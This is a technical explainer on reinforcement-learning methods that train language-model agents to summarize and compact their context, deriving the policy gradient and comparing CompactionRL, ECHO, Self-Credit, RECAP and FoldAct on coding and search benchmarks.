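Letting an agent edit any part of its context can also increase the compute needed to run it. Folding removes text only from the end of the context, but deleting something earlier means the model has to recompute its stored results for all the text after the deletion.

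Suppose an agent has a context of 30,000 tokens and deletes a 2,000-token search result that comes after the first 3,000. The model then has to reprocess the 25,000 tokens that followed it. If reused tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones, the next call costs as much as 25,300 new tokens, compared with 3,000 without the deletion. Each later call saves the equivalent of only 200 new tokens, so the deletion needs more than 100 further calls to recover its cost. Replacing the whole history with a 1,000-token summary recovers its cost much sooner, because little is left to process.

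Satish and colleagues found the same effect when they cleared old tool results from the context of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Clearing them only when the context reached a set length reduced the estimated input cost on SWE-bench Verified by 29 per cent compared with keeping everything. Clearing them after every step reduced it by 5 per cent, and the agent solved slightly fewer problems.

An agent that edits rarely can avoid most of this cost. The Memory as Action agents made about four edits in an eight-question task, and the 7B version finished its runs in 40 per cent less time than the agent without the editing tool. AutoCompact replaces the whole earlier history at once. Its large advantage on small budgets already accounts for the lost reuse, because Zhang and colleagues charged a fifth of the normal price for reused tokens and the full price for the rest.

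## How does the final reward reach what was written before a summary?

Most of the methods above train summaries, notes and return messages with a reward that arrives only when the task ends. By then the harness has deleted the summarized history, and the model has written its answer in a context containing little more than the summary. A reward for the answer can still improve the summary, and a little algebra shows why.

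### The gradient of a rollout with summaries

Training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$. This requires the gradient of $J$, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the expected reward fastest.

As before, $s_t$ is the context at step $t$, $a_t$ is what the model writes and $o_t$ is the tool result. Some of the $a_t$ are summaries. Let $h_t$ be everything that has happened before step $t$, including text that the harness has since deleted. If summaries divide a rollout $\tau$ into $K$ segments, and $\mathcal{T}_k$ is the set of steps in segment $k$, then the probability of the rollout is

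$$p_\theta(\tau) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \prod_{t \in \mathcal{T}_k} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $P$ is the environment, such as a search engine or a set of files. The environment does not depend on $\theta$, because the same query returns the same results whatever the weights are. The rule that rebuilds the context does not depend on $\theta$ either. It is deterministic once the model has written a summary, so it contributes a factor of 1.

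Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_k} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The expected reward is the sum of $p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$ over all possible rollouts, where $R(\tau)$ is the final reward. Since $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, its gradient is

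$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_k} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

Lu and colleagues prove this result for SUPO. Each $a_t$ is a sequence of tokens, and its log-probability is the sum of theirs. The gradient is therefore the final reward times the sum of the gradients of every token's log-probability, each computed using the context the model had when it wrote that token.

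When training processes the second segment, it treats the summary at the start as a fixed input, like the task itself. No gradient passes through the summary's text, so the update does not account for how a different wording would have changed the later actions. The summary improves only through its own term in the sum. If rollouts with a certain kind of summary succeed more often, training makes that kind of summary more likely.

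For example, suppose that a coding agent's summary includes a crucial file path with probability $p$. The agent then fixes the bug 80 per cent of the time if it has the path and 20 per cent of the time if it doesn't. The expected reward is $0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$, so it rises by 0.6 per unit of $p$. The formula gives the same answer from rewards and summary probabilities alone. The derivative of the summary's log-probability is $1/p$ if the path is there and $-1/(1-p)$ if it is missing, so the average is

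$$p \cdot 0.8 \cdot \frac{1}{p} - (1-p) \cdot 0.2 \cdot \frac{1}{1-p} = 0.6$$

Having to use the original context can slow training. When an agent rewrites its context at every turn, training has to process each turn's context separately. *FoldAct* reduces this processing by training on only some of the turns, and reports a 5.19-fold speedup. But if the chosen turns are mostly late ones, early summaries get less training than the formula specifies.

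*FoldAct* also argues that summaries violate a basic assumption of reinforcement learning, because the model writes part of what it will later read. An update changes the summaries and therefore the contexts the agent works in, and bad summaries could lead to bad updates until training collapses. The derivation above does not need that assumption. An agent's actions always affect what it sees next, as when a search query determines the results, and the formula applies to summaries in the same way.

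A more reasonable, practical worry is that training often makes several updates on rollouts from a slightly older version of the model, whose summaries differ from those the current version would write. The ratio $r$ in GRPO and PPO corrects for the changed probability of each token, but not for the changed contexts. Ordinary agents have this problem too, and it stays small as long as the updates are small.

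### Why is one shared advantage valid but noisy?

In practice, training uses an advantage in place of the raw reward. Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the average gradient, provided that the baseline doesn't depend on what the model wrote. The probabilities of all possible actions always add up to 1, so

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0$$

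and a constant times zero is still zero. GRPO's baseline, the group average, breaks the condition slightly because it includes the rollout's own reward. With eight rollouts, this makes the average gradient an eighth smaller but leaves its direction unchanged.

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes text generation as an undiscounted process with a reward only at the last step. The reward still to come is then the same at every earlier token, so every token can receive the same advantage, however many summaries separate it from the end of the task. ReSum and SUPO share one advantage across segments for this reason, and *MEMENTO* (2026) does the same for notes its agent took in earlier context windows. *MaxIM* (2026) instead discounts later rewards as it passes them back to earlier turns, so its summaries do not all get the same credit.

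The shared advantage is right on average, but any single rollout can be misleading. Suppose the coding agent includes the path half the time. It then succeeds in half its attempts, so the baseline is 0.5.

| | Agent succeeds | Agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Path in the summary | 40% of rollouts | 10% |
| Path missing | 10% | 40% |

In a fifth of the rollouts, the agent either fails with the path or succeeds without it, and training pushes the summary in the wrong direction. About seven rollouts are enough for the average push to be twice its standard error. But the path in this example is unusually important. If it raised the success rate only from 45 to 55 per cent, 45 per cent of rollouts would push the wrong way, and reaching the same confidence would take about 400 rollouts.

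*RECAP* (2026) gives the same reason for looking beyond the final reward: the effect of one compaction depends on many later actions, and perhaps on further compactions. In a longer task, the result is more likely to be determined by something other than that compaction.

Giving tokens different weights is one way to reduce the noise. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) writes the gradient for agents in a general form that gives each generated token its own weight. With a shared advantage, this weight is the same throughout a rollout. CompactionRL, ECHO and Self-Credit each set it differently.

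### How much weight does a summary get?

Even with a shared advantage, the weight of a token depends on how training averages over the batch. Take two rollouts:

- Rollout A has one segment of 10,000 tokens and no summary.
- Rollout B has three segments of 10,000 tokens each and two summaries of 1,000 tokens each.

If training averages within each segment first and counts each summary as its own segment, a 1,000-token summary has as much influence as 10,000 tokens of work, so each summary token counts ten times as much as each work token. If training averages over all tokens at once, every token counts the same, and the summaries make up 2,000 of the 42,000 tokens. The table shows each part's share of the total weight.

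| Training averages over | Rollout A | Work in rollout B | Summaries in rollout B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 50.0% | 46.9% | 3.1% |
| Segments | 16.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Tokens | 23.8% | 71.4% | 4.8% |

Averaging over tokens fits the derivation best, because the gradient is a sum over tokens and dividing it by the number of tokens in the batch does not change its direction. Averaging gives long rollouts more influence than short ones, as the sum already does.

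If summaries are 10 per cent of the tokens, they get 10 per cent of the training signal, even though a bad summary can ruin everything that follows. To correct this, *FoldAct* calculates separate losses for summaries and actions, so that the summaries' influence no longer depends on their length.

Li and colleagues have the opposite concern, that short segments get too much weight. Both concerns can be reasonable, because extra weight may help a model learn to summarize faster but also amplifies the noise in the shared reward and changes the balance between learning to summarize and learning to do the task.

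### CompactionRL: a critic and a correction for distance

CompactionRL (Li et al., July 2026) trains coding agents that summarize when their context window is nearly full. It uses PPO with a critic instead of comparing rollouts within a group. Li and colleagues argue that group comparison is awkward here because rollouts have different numbers of segments. If every segment counts as a sample, a rollout with many summaries has too much influence on the group's average. SUPO avoids this by averaging over rollouts, but it still gives every segment of a rollout the same advantage. Using a critic avoids both problems.

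PPO usually calculates these advantages with a method called generalized advantage estimation, or GAE. It starts from the change in the critic's prediction after each token:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the context at token $t$, $V$ is the critic's prediction of the final reward, and $r_t$ is the reward at that token, which is zero until the end. The advantage then adds up this change and all later ones, with less weight on those further away:

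$$A_t = \sum_{\ell \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^{\ell}\, \delta_{t+\ell}$$

The number $\gamma$ determines how much a later reward is worth, and $\lambda$ determines how much the advantage estimate depends on later steps. If $\lambda$ is 0, a token's advantage depends only on the next change in the critic's prediction. If $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, the later predictions cancel out and the advantage is the final reward minus the prediction at that token.

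CompactionRL trains on each segment separately, with summaries as segments of their own, and places the final reward at the end of each one. Without a correction, this makes the first summary look as if the agent finished the task immediately afterwards. Li and colleagues therefore multiply the advantage by a factor that depends on how much of the rollout was still to come:

$$\hat{A}_{s,i} = (\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}}\, A^{\text{local}}_{s,i}$$

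where $A^{\text{local}}_{s,i}$ is the advantage of token $i$ calculated within segment $s$, and $N_{>s}$ is the number of trained tokens in all later segments. With $\gamma = 1$, $\lambda = 0.9999$ and 10,000 later tokens, the factor is $0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$. With 30,000 later tokens it is about 0.05. An early summary therefore gets a much smaller update than a late one, while SUPO treats them equally.

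CompactionRL still gives the same value to a success after 100,000 tokens as to one after 1,000, because it uses $\gamma = 1$. Only $\lambda$ is below 1, and it affects how training estimates the advantage, not the objective. A lower $\lambda$ reduces the noise from distant events but makes the estimate depend more on the critic.

The 0.9999 is only an illustration, because CompactionRL sets $\lambda = 1 - 1/(1.5\,l)$, where $l$ is the "response length". If this is the length of the whole rollout, even the first tokens keep about half of their advantage. If it is the length of the segment, a 1,000-token summary with 10,000 tokens still to come would keep only about a thousandth. The second reading would leave early summaries almost no training signal, so the first fits better with the gains Li and colleagues report from training them.

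Li and colleagues call the correction an approximation to credit assignment over the full rollout, and say that it may not capture the long-term effects of early summaries across several compactions. The formula shows one reason. The correction discounts the final reward as it would in one continuous rollout, but it does not compare the critic's predictions just before and just after the harness deletes the history. That comparison would be the most direct way to detect a bad summary.

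Suppose the critic predicts a 50 per cent chance of success at the end of a summary, but only 30 per cent once the agent has just the summary to work from. The prediction stays at 30 per cent for 10,000 tokens, until the agent finds a missing file and succeeds. With $\lambda = 0.9999$, GAE over the full rollout would give the end of the summary an advantage of $-0.2 + 0.37 \times 0.7 \approx 0.06$, because the initial drop cancels most of the later gain. CompactionRL's estimate is $0.37 \times (1 - 0.5) \approx 0.18$, three times as large, because it leaves out the drop from 50 to 30 per cent.

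### Results with the same window

Li and colleagues trained two open models on software tasks, GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters, 64,000-token window) and GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion parameters, 80,000-token window). They had first fine-tuned the larger model on runs by GLM-4.7. The agent could summarize up to three times per task, and the harness kept the agent's last two turns word for word. They trained each critic alone for 50 steps before training the agent, then updated the critic twice for every agent update so that its predictions kept up with the changing agent.

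The tests used 200 problems from SWE-bench Verified and all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The table gives the percentage solved, averaged over two runs. All the agents could summarize during the tests, and each model had the same context window throughout.

| Training | 30B, SWE-bench | 30B, Terminal-Bench | 106B, SWE-bench | 106B, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 13.4 | 59.8 | 21.4 |
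| PPO without compaction | 48.0 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| CompactionRL, summaries not trained | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.5 |
| CompactionRL | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.8 | 24.5 |

The most useful comparison is the third row, where the agent wrote summaries and continued from them during training but was not trained on the summaries' tokens. This version achieved about 70 per cent of the full method's gain on SWE-bench Verified. Training on the summaries as well added 1.5 points for the smaller model and 2.3 for the larger one, or about three and five problems out of 200. Most of the benefit seems to come from practice at coding and at working from summaries, which would also explain why ReSum's agents improved even though the summarizer was not trained.

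On Terminal-Bench, almost all of the gain appeared only when training included the summaries, but the difference was just seven tasks for the smaller model and about three for the larger one.

Ordinary PPO did not reliably prepare the agents for summaries. It raised the larger model's scores on both benchmarks but slightly lowered the smaller model's. CompactionRL made the 30B agent dependent on compaction. When Li and colleagues switched summaries off, the trained agent solved only 43.7 per cent of the SWE-bench problems, fewer than the untrained model, and more of its attempts ran out of context space.

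They then trained the larger model with parts of the method removed. With the full method, it averaged 66.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified in repeated tests, with a standard deviation of 0.7.

| Training of the 106B model | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| CompactionRL | 66.4 |
| Without the correction for distance | 63.0 |
| Without averaging over tokens | 60.0 |
| None | 59.8 |

Removing token averaging eliminated almost all of the gain. This is evidence that giving short segments extra weight can seriously hurt performance, though the change also affects the balance between long and short rollouts, so the summaries may not be the only cause. The correction for distance added 3.4 points. The order was the same on Terminal-Bench, where the full method scored 24.5 per cent, compared with 22.5 without the correction and 21.3 without token averaging.

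SUPO, by Lu and colleagues, also averages over tokens but does not use a critic. CompactionRL does use one, but its training still took fewer GPU-hours in total on the same 1,405 tasks (1,472, compared with 1,600 for SUPO), with nearly the same number of generated tokens.

These experiments involve few summaries per task. The trained 106B agent solved 65.3 per cent of the problems when allowed one summary and 66.4 per cent when allowed three. The results show that the correction helps when a rollout has one or a few summaries, but they hardly test it on a fact that must be carried through ten.

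### ECHO: credit for the turns that the agent reused

A critic has to learn which contexts are promising, whereas *ECHO* uses what the agent chooses to keep as a guide to which turns deserve credit. Xie and colleagues argue that an ordinary summary hides this information because it merges many turns into one text, so a given fact can no longer be traced during training to the turn that supplied it.

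ECHO keeps the link between each note and its source:

1. After every tool call, the model writes a short note on what it found, and the harness stores the note under the number of that turn.
2. When the context is full, the model picks the numbers of up to eight useful notes.
3. The harness builds a new context from the task, those notes and the latest three turns. It keeps the other notes in storage, so the model can pick them at a later point.
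4. If the rollout does better than its group's average, training rewards the turns whose notes are in the final context.

The weight of a token is $\mu \max(A, 0)$, where $A$ is the usual group advantage. The factor $\mu$ is 1 for everything the model wrote after the last rebuild, for the turns selected into the final context, for the notes on those turns, and for the choices of which notes to keep. It is 0 for everything else. Because of the $\max$, the model learns nothing from rollouts that do worse than average. Xie and colleagues chose this because the selected turns in a failed rollout may have been misleading, or may have been useful but misused by the agent.

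In the invented lighthouse example, suppose the agent finds the local history page in turn 1 and opens it in turn 2. It opens the painter's biography in turn 3 and finds the engineer's obituary in turn 4. Its final context contains the notes from turns 2 and 4, and its answer is correct. ECHO gives credit to turns 2 and 4 and none to the detour in turn 3, whereas GRPO would reinforce all four. But ECHO also gives no credit to turn 1, even though the agent had to find the page before it could open it.

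The method also assigns credit based only on the final context. If a note helped the agent halfway through but the agent later dropped it, the turn that wrote the note gets no credit for it. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this approximation and plan to trace credit through all the rebuilds of the context. ECHO's weights no longer follow the gradient derived above, so its gradient estimate is somewhat biased but less noisy.

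On BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-32B scored 43.4 per cent with ECHO, 7.3 points more than with SUPO at the same 32,000-token window. By the end of training, ECHO used 45.3 turns per question, compared with 62.5 for SUPO. With a 30B mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, ECHO reached about 35 per cent, compared with 22.9 for GRPO. SUPO improved at first but had fallen to 13.3 per cent by step 50, while its rollouts kept getting longer.

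Xie and colleagues also tested the trained 32B agents on other tasks, including combined questions, code and web search, without further training. ECHO averaged 40.2 per cent and SUPO 34.8. A version with ECHO's notes but the usual shared advantage averaged 35.6, so most of ECHO's lead came from how it assigns credit. But that version also trains on failed rollouts, so the comparison does not show whether ECHO gains more from choosing the right turns or from ignoring failures.

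### Self-Credit: checking citations against other attempts

An agent can misjudge which turns mattered, and training that rewards cited turns may encourage it to cite everything. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a method from Meta, addresses this by comparing the citations in several attempts at the same task. When its context is full, the agent writes an ordinary summary and must also list the numbers of the turns that contained critical evidence. It gives another list at the end of the rollout to cover the last segment.

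Training then matches each turn with similar turns in the group's other rollouts. For a search agent, two searches match if they return largely the same documents. Each turn's advantage is the shared advantage times a weight that depends on which other rollouts cited a matching turn.

| Turn | Weight if this rollout succeeded | Weight if this rollout failed |
|---|---|---|
| Cited in at least two successes and no failures | largest boost | – |
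| Cited in at least two failures and no successes | – | extra penalty |
| Cited in both successes and failures | 1 | 1 |
| Cited, with no repeated evidence | ordinary boost | 1 |
| Not cited | 1 | 1 |

If two failed attempts at the lighthouse question both cited the painter's biography and no successful attempt did, training would penalize the turn that opened it more than the other turns in those attempts. If successful attempts had cited it too, the evidence would be mixed and the turn would keep its normal advantage. The extra penalty is strongest early in training and then weakens, to give the agent more freedom to explore. Unlike ECHO, Self-Credit learns from failures and still trains on turns that no attempt cited.

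Yin and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 747 BrowseComp-Plus questions and tested them on the other 83, with three training runs per method. They reran the competing methods themselves. GiGPO, an earlier method, compares matching turns across rollouts but does not compact the context. The table gives average accuracy in per cent and the number of turns per question.

| Method | 32B accuracy | 32B turns | 8B accuracy | 8B turns |
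|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.3 | 13.2 | 27.7 | 10.8 |
| GiGPO | 38.2 | 10.9 | 26.1 | 6.7 |
| SUPO | 36.9 | 40.8 | 32.1 | 13.4 |
| ECHO | 41.4 | 45.8 | 32.1 | 62.6 |
| Self-Credit | 47.0 | 39.4 | 40.6 | 37.9 |

Self-Credit led by 5.6 points with the larger model and 8.5 with the smaller one, or about five and seven questions respectively. SUPO's score with the 32B model had a standard deviation of 4.6 points across runs, so its gap to ECHO could be chance. With the 8B model, ECHO did no better than SUPO but used almost five times as many turns.

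Yin and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Gemma4-E4B, for web research. On GAIA, Self-Credit scored 39.2 per cent, GRPO 34.3, ECHO 32.0 and SUPO 27.2. On xBench-DeepSearch, Self-Credit scored 16.7 per cent and GRPO 11.3, while ECHO and SUPO scored lower. Compaction with a shared advantage did worse than no compaction on both benchmarks.

To see which parts of the method matter, they removed them one at a time on BrowseComp-Plus.

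| Version | 32B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 47.0 | 40.6 |
| Boosts every cited turn in a success, without comparing rollouts | 41.0 | 28.9 |
| No extra penalty for repeated failures | 34.9 | 26.5 |
| Keeps the boost for turns with mixed evidence | 41.0 | 31.3 |
| Compares all turns, not only cited ones | 42.2 | 27.7 |
| Random citations | 38.6 | 32.5 |

With citations but without the comparison between rollouts, the 8B model scored 28.9 per cent, lower than the 32.1 per cent SUPO scored without citations. The penalty for repeated failures mattered most. Without it, the 8B model searched excessively and did not learn to commit to an answer. Yin and colleagues think this happened because the model was optimizing for the extra credit given to cited turns.

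This is in tension with ignoring failures, as ECHO does. The two methods differ in many other ways, and ECHO may need a penalty less because it also limits which successful turns get credit. But failed attempts evidently contain useful information when training can compare them with successes.

Yin and colleagues also checked whether the agents cited the right turns. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a list includes most of the relevant turns and few irrelevant ones. When the relevant turns were the searches that found a document with the answer, the 32B model's citations scored 59.7 with Self-Credit and 39.7 with ECHO. Citing every turn would have scored 43.1. ECHO did better when the relevant turns were those that opened such a document, scoring 40.7 to Self-Credit's 36.0. When a stronger model judged which turns were important, Self-Credit scored 71.7, ECHO scored 60.6, and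 citing every turn would have scored 60.1.

Finding a document is only a rough sign that a turn mattered, since a search that rules out a wrong candidate can matter just as much. Self-Credit also assumes that turns contribute to the result independently, which is rarely true when each step of a search builds on the last. Finally, it needs turns that match, which is easy to check for searches by comparing their results but harder for coding, where two agents may fix the same bug with quite different edits.

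Self-Credit is better at assigning credit to the turns before a summary than to the summary itself. It leaves summaries out of the comparison between rollouts and gives every summary in a successful rollout the ordinary boost. If a summary omits the lighthouse designer's name and the agent has to search for it again but still answers the question correctly, training reinforces that summary as strongly as a complete one.

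## Can a summary be graded before the task ends?

Grading each summary separately is one way to avoid reinforcing incomplete ones, but researchers disagree about whether a reliable grade is possible. Li and colleagues decided against separate grades in CompactionRL because a hand-made measure may not reflect which details the agent will need later. For example, if training rewarded summaries for the number of file paths they contained, the model would learn to list paths whether or not the agent needed them for the remaining work.

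*RECAP*, published in November 2026, starts from the opposite concern, that the final reward is too noisy to judge any single summary by. It ignores a summary's wording and counts the summary as good if the agent then acts as it would have with the full history, so nobody has to specify what the summary should contain.

### RECAP: acting as if the history were still there

Suppose that a coding agent has just compacted its history and is about to open a file, and that each file name is a single token.

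| Next token | With the full history | With a summary that omits the path | With a summary that includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| parser.py | 90% | 30% | 85% |
| lexer.py | 5% | 60% | 8% |
| anything else | 5% | 10% | 7% |
| KL divergence from the full history | – | 1.23 | 0.01 |

The KL divergence is large when the agent's choices differ from those it would have made with the full history. RECAP adds it up over every token the agent writes until the next compaction or the end of the task. Let $m$ be the summary, $h$ the context before compaction, $\tilde h$ the rebuilt context, and $x_{<j}$ everything after the compaction that comes before token $j$. The *distortion* of the summary is

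$$D(m) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_j D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde h, x_{<j}) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h, x_{<j})\big)\right]$$

The same model produces both sets of probabilities. It acts as the teacher when it sees the full history, and the update treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed.

The average distortion depends on the model's weights in two ways, because they determine both which summaries the model writes and how it acts afterwards. The product rule therefore splits the gradient into two parts:

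$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_m[-D(m)] = \mathbb{E}_m\big[-D(m)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid h)\big] + \mathbb{E}_m\big[-\nabla_\theta D(m)\big]$$

The left-hand part is an ordinary reward for the summary, equal to minus its distortion. Every token of the summary gets the same reward, less the average for summaries at the same point in the other rollouts of that task. The right-hand part teaches the agent's later actions token by token. Each token $x_j$ that the agent wrote gets the advantage

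$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_j \mid h, x_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(x_j \mid \tilde h, x_{<j})}$$

This is positive if the token would have been more likely with the full history than with the summary. In the example, if the summary leaves out the path, the token gets $\ln(0.05/0.60) \approx -2.5$ when the agent opens lexer.py and $\ln(0.90/0.30) \approx 1.1$ when it opens parser.py. To keep the calculation simple, RECAP leaves out a term for how each action changes the text the agent sees later.

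Training an agent on the right actions can't make up for a fact missing from its summary. If the summary omits a file's path, the agent can't know which file to open, so the training may only encourage it to guess. Training should help more when the summary contains the necessary information but the agent doesn't yet use it well.

Neither part needs extra rollouts. The agent has already written its summary and continued the task, and the rollout recorded how likely each token was. Training only has to run the model over the same tokens again with the old history in front of them. This takes no new tool calls or generated text, but with a 32,000-token window the model may have to read nearly 64,000 tokens in that pass. RECAP reports that total training time stays about the same.

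RECAP then adds this advantage to the usual one from the final reward, after multiplying it by a small weight $\lambda$.

The grade covers only the work before the next compaction, so a summary gets no credit for keeping a detail that the agent first needs later. At the second compaction, the "full history" also begins with the first summary. If that summary dropped a fact, the teacher doesn't have it either, and only the final reward can penalize the loss.

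### What RECAP gained

The experiments used Qwen3.5-4B with a 32,000-token window. They allowed up to three compactions per task and kept the latest turn word for word. Each agent trained on 300 problems of one kind. The tests used 150 held-out BrowseComp-Plus questions and all of SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the percentage solved, averaged over four test runs, with the standard deviation across runs.

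| Training | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 ± 3.1 | 45.8 ± 1.3 |
| GRPO with the final reward only | 58.2 ± 1.5 | 46.8 ± 1.4 |
| RECAP | 62.8 ± 3.9 | 51.1 ± 1.0 |

RECAP gets about seven more search questions and 21 more coding problems right than GRPO. The coding lead is less likely to be due to chance, because it is large compared with the spread across test runs.

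However, the coding result depends heavily on the weight $\lambda$. The agent solved 51.1 per cent of the problems with a weight of 0.03 and 49.8 per cent with 1.0, but 46.3 per cent with 0.1 and 46.5 per cent with 0.3, both slightly lower than with GRPO. The researchers chose 0.03 using 100 separate problems, where the agent solved only one more problem than with 1.0. On search, all four weights beat GRPO, with scores between 60.0 and 62.8 per cent.

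The researchers also tested the two training signals separately. Summary lengths are in tokens.

| Added to GRPO | Search score | Search summary length | Coding score | Coding summary length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.2 | 1,146 | 46.8 | 966 |
| Reward for the summary | 56.7 | 1,788 | 47.9 | 917 |
| Teaching of later actions | 60.3 | 468 | 47.1 | 557 |
| Both | 62.8 | 709 | 51.1 | 1,003 |

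On search tasks, rewarding only the summary lowered the score by 1.5 points and made the summaries much longer. Copying more of the history is an easy way to keep the agent's behaviour unchanged, and the distortion measure doesn't penalize length. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the summaries became slightly shorter on coding tasks.

The two signals helped more together than their separate effects would suggest. On coding, they added 1.1 and 0.3 points separately but 4.3 together. Perhaps the agent has to learn to use good summaries before better summaries can help it much. The separate effects are small enough to be chance, though, so the table is better evidence for combining the signals than for using either one alone.

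The method's equations sum the distortion over the agent's tokens, but the published pseudocode averages it, which divides the advantage of each later token by the length of the whole continuation. With a 2,000-token continuation and $\lambda = 0.1$, an advantage of −2.5 shrinks to about −0.0001, while the task advantage is around 1. Such a weak signal seems unlikely to have cut the search summaries from 1,146 to 468 tokens, so the training code may scale it differently.

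RECAP's agents also made fewer tool calls than agents trained with GRPO. The search agent made 19.9 per question instead of 23.4, and the coding agent made 145.6 instead of 158.9. RECAP's lead was largest when the test cut the context window to 16,000 tokens, which forced the agents to compact more often.

### FoldAct: keeping behaviour consistent

*FoldAct*, released in December 2025, had already compared an agent's behaviour with and without its history, though the aim was to keep training stable as the model's summaries changed. It added a *consistency loss*, which penalizes the KL divergence between the model's predictions from the compacted context and from the full history. This resembles how RECAP teaches later actions, except that FoldAct always uses the complete history for comparison, not just the context before the latest compaction.

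FoldAct grades a summary with fixed rewards rather than with the comparison. A summary earns 0.2 if the agent used it and the task succeeded, and −0.2 if the model wrote it when there was nothing to summarize. Only the penalty can be given before the task ends, because the bonus is another outcome reward. The bonus is also the same for a complete summary as for one that forced the agent to repeat a search.

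The developers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching. Without the consistency loss, the model began producing long stretches of repeated text after about 50 steps, and training collapsed at step 173. With it, training remained stable and the average response stayed between about 1,200 and 1,400 tokens. The consistency loss seems to have prevented the collapse here, but it isn't always needed, since SUPO and CompactionRL trained agents to summarize without such a loss.

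Its effect on the scores was mixed. The share of answers that exactly matched the correct one rose from 26.7 to 29.5 per cent on HotpotQA and fell from 29.2 to 29.0 per cent on PopQA, another set of factual questions. A separate version for web search scored 45.0 per cent on GAIA, compared with 33.0 for WebSailor-7B, but the two agents had different training data. The consistency loss also increased the time per training step from 98 to 934 seconds. FoldAct's reported 5.19-fold speedup already includes this slowdown, but it is relative to training on every turn with the full history, which ran out of memory.

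### Do summaries need more weight?

FoldAct aims to make summaries count for more than their share of the tokens. Averaging over segments is one way to give short summaries more weight, but CompactionRL lost nearly all of its gain when it did this.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because averaging over segments raises the weight of both summaries and ordinary actions in short segments, such as a final segment in which the agent runs one test and declares the task finished. FoldAct puts summaries and actions into separate losses, which would not change the balance among the actions.

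It is also unclear how much extra weight FoldAct gives to summaries. Its published formula multiplies the probability ratios of all the summary tokens in a turn, and the gradient of that product is a sum over tokens. At the start of each update, splitting the loss into summary and action parts therefore leaves every token's weight unchanged, and the only change is that summaries have their own reward. The formula does not average each loss over its own tokens. If it did, and then added the two losses, summaries with 10 per cent of the tokens would get half of the total weight, and each summary token would count nine times as much as an action token.

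Since extra weight also amplifies the noise in the final reward, it might be safer with a more precise grade.

Neither paper tests the disputed point directly. FoldAct has no run with a single combined loss, and CompactionRL has no run that raises only the weight of summaries. A better experiment would average the loss over tokens, multiply the weight of summary tokens by two, five or ten, and change nothing else. RECAP avoids the question by giving every token in a rollout the same weight and changing the summary's reward instead. For now, CompactionRL's ablation is a good reason to be cautious about weighting summaries heavily when the only reward comes at the end of the task.

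### Learning from short continuations

RECAP and FoldAct rely on the full history being a good guide to what the agent should do. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, argue that it is a good guide only while it is short. They gave a small reasoning model 64 unrelated multiplication problems to solve in order. Its accuracy fell below 5 per cent on the last few, although they were no harder than the first. Overall, it solved 46.9 per cent of the problems, but 74.0 per cent when they replaced its context every 2,048 tokens with the question and the last 256 tokens of its text.

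They therefore train a summarizer to preserve the model's behaviour in short contexts. The model that does the reasoning, which they call the solver, stays fixed. The training data require no correct answers:

1. The solver works on a question for 4,096 tokens.
2. It continues from that point eight times, for up to 1,024 tokens each.
3. The summarizer writes eight candidate summaries of the first 4,096 tokens, leaving out the last 128, which stay word for word.
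4. For each candidate, the solver calculates how likely it would have been to write the same eight continuations from the question, the summary and those last 128 tokens.
5. GRPO rewards the summaries that reduce these probabilities least.

The solver does the first two steps once and reuses the results throughout training. RECAP follows the agent from the summary and checks whether its actions still make sense given the history. Cao and Xie do the reverse, following the solver from its full reasoning and checking whether the summary would have led to the same result.

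A plain average over the tokens did not work well because it strongly favoured copying the end of the text, which is usually the best guide to the next few words. Cao and Xie count only the tokens that are easier to predict from the full text than from its final part. RECAP has no such correction. Most of what an agent writes after a compaction is routine, so one wrong file path could easily have little effect on an average over thousands of tokens.

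The table shows the percentage of correct answers with Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the solver, a summarizer of the same size, and a total of 32,000 tokens of reasoning. The last three rows are logic puzzles.

| | No summaries | Untrained summarizer | Trained summarizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.4 | 45.0 | 46.5 |
| Zebra | 48.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 |
| Sokoban | 37.5 | 34.0 | 41.6 |
| Futoshiki | 45.2 | 34.2 | 46.1 |

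On mathematics, most of the gain came from shortening the context, and training the summarizer added only 1.5 points. With 128,000 tokens of reasoning, even that difference disappeared, perhaps because the solver could work out again what a poor summary had left out. Training mattered more on Sokoban and Futoshiki, where untrained summaries hurt performance overall.

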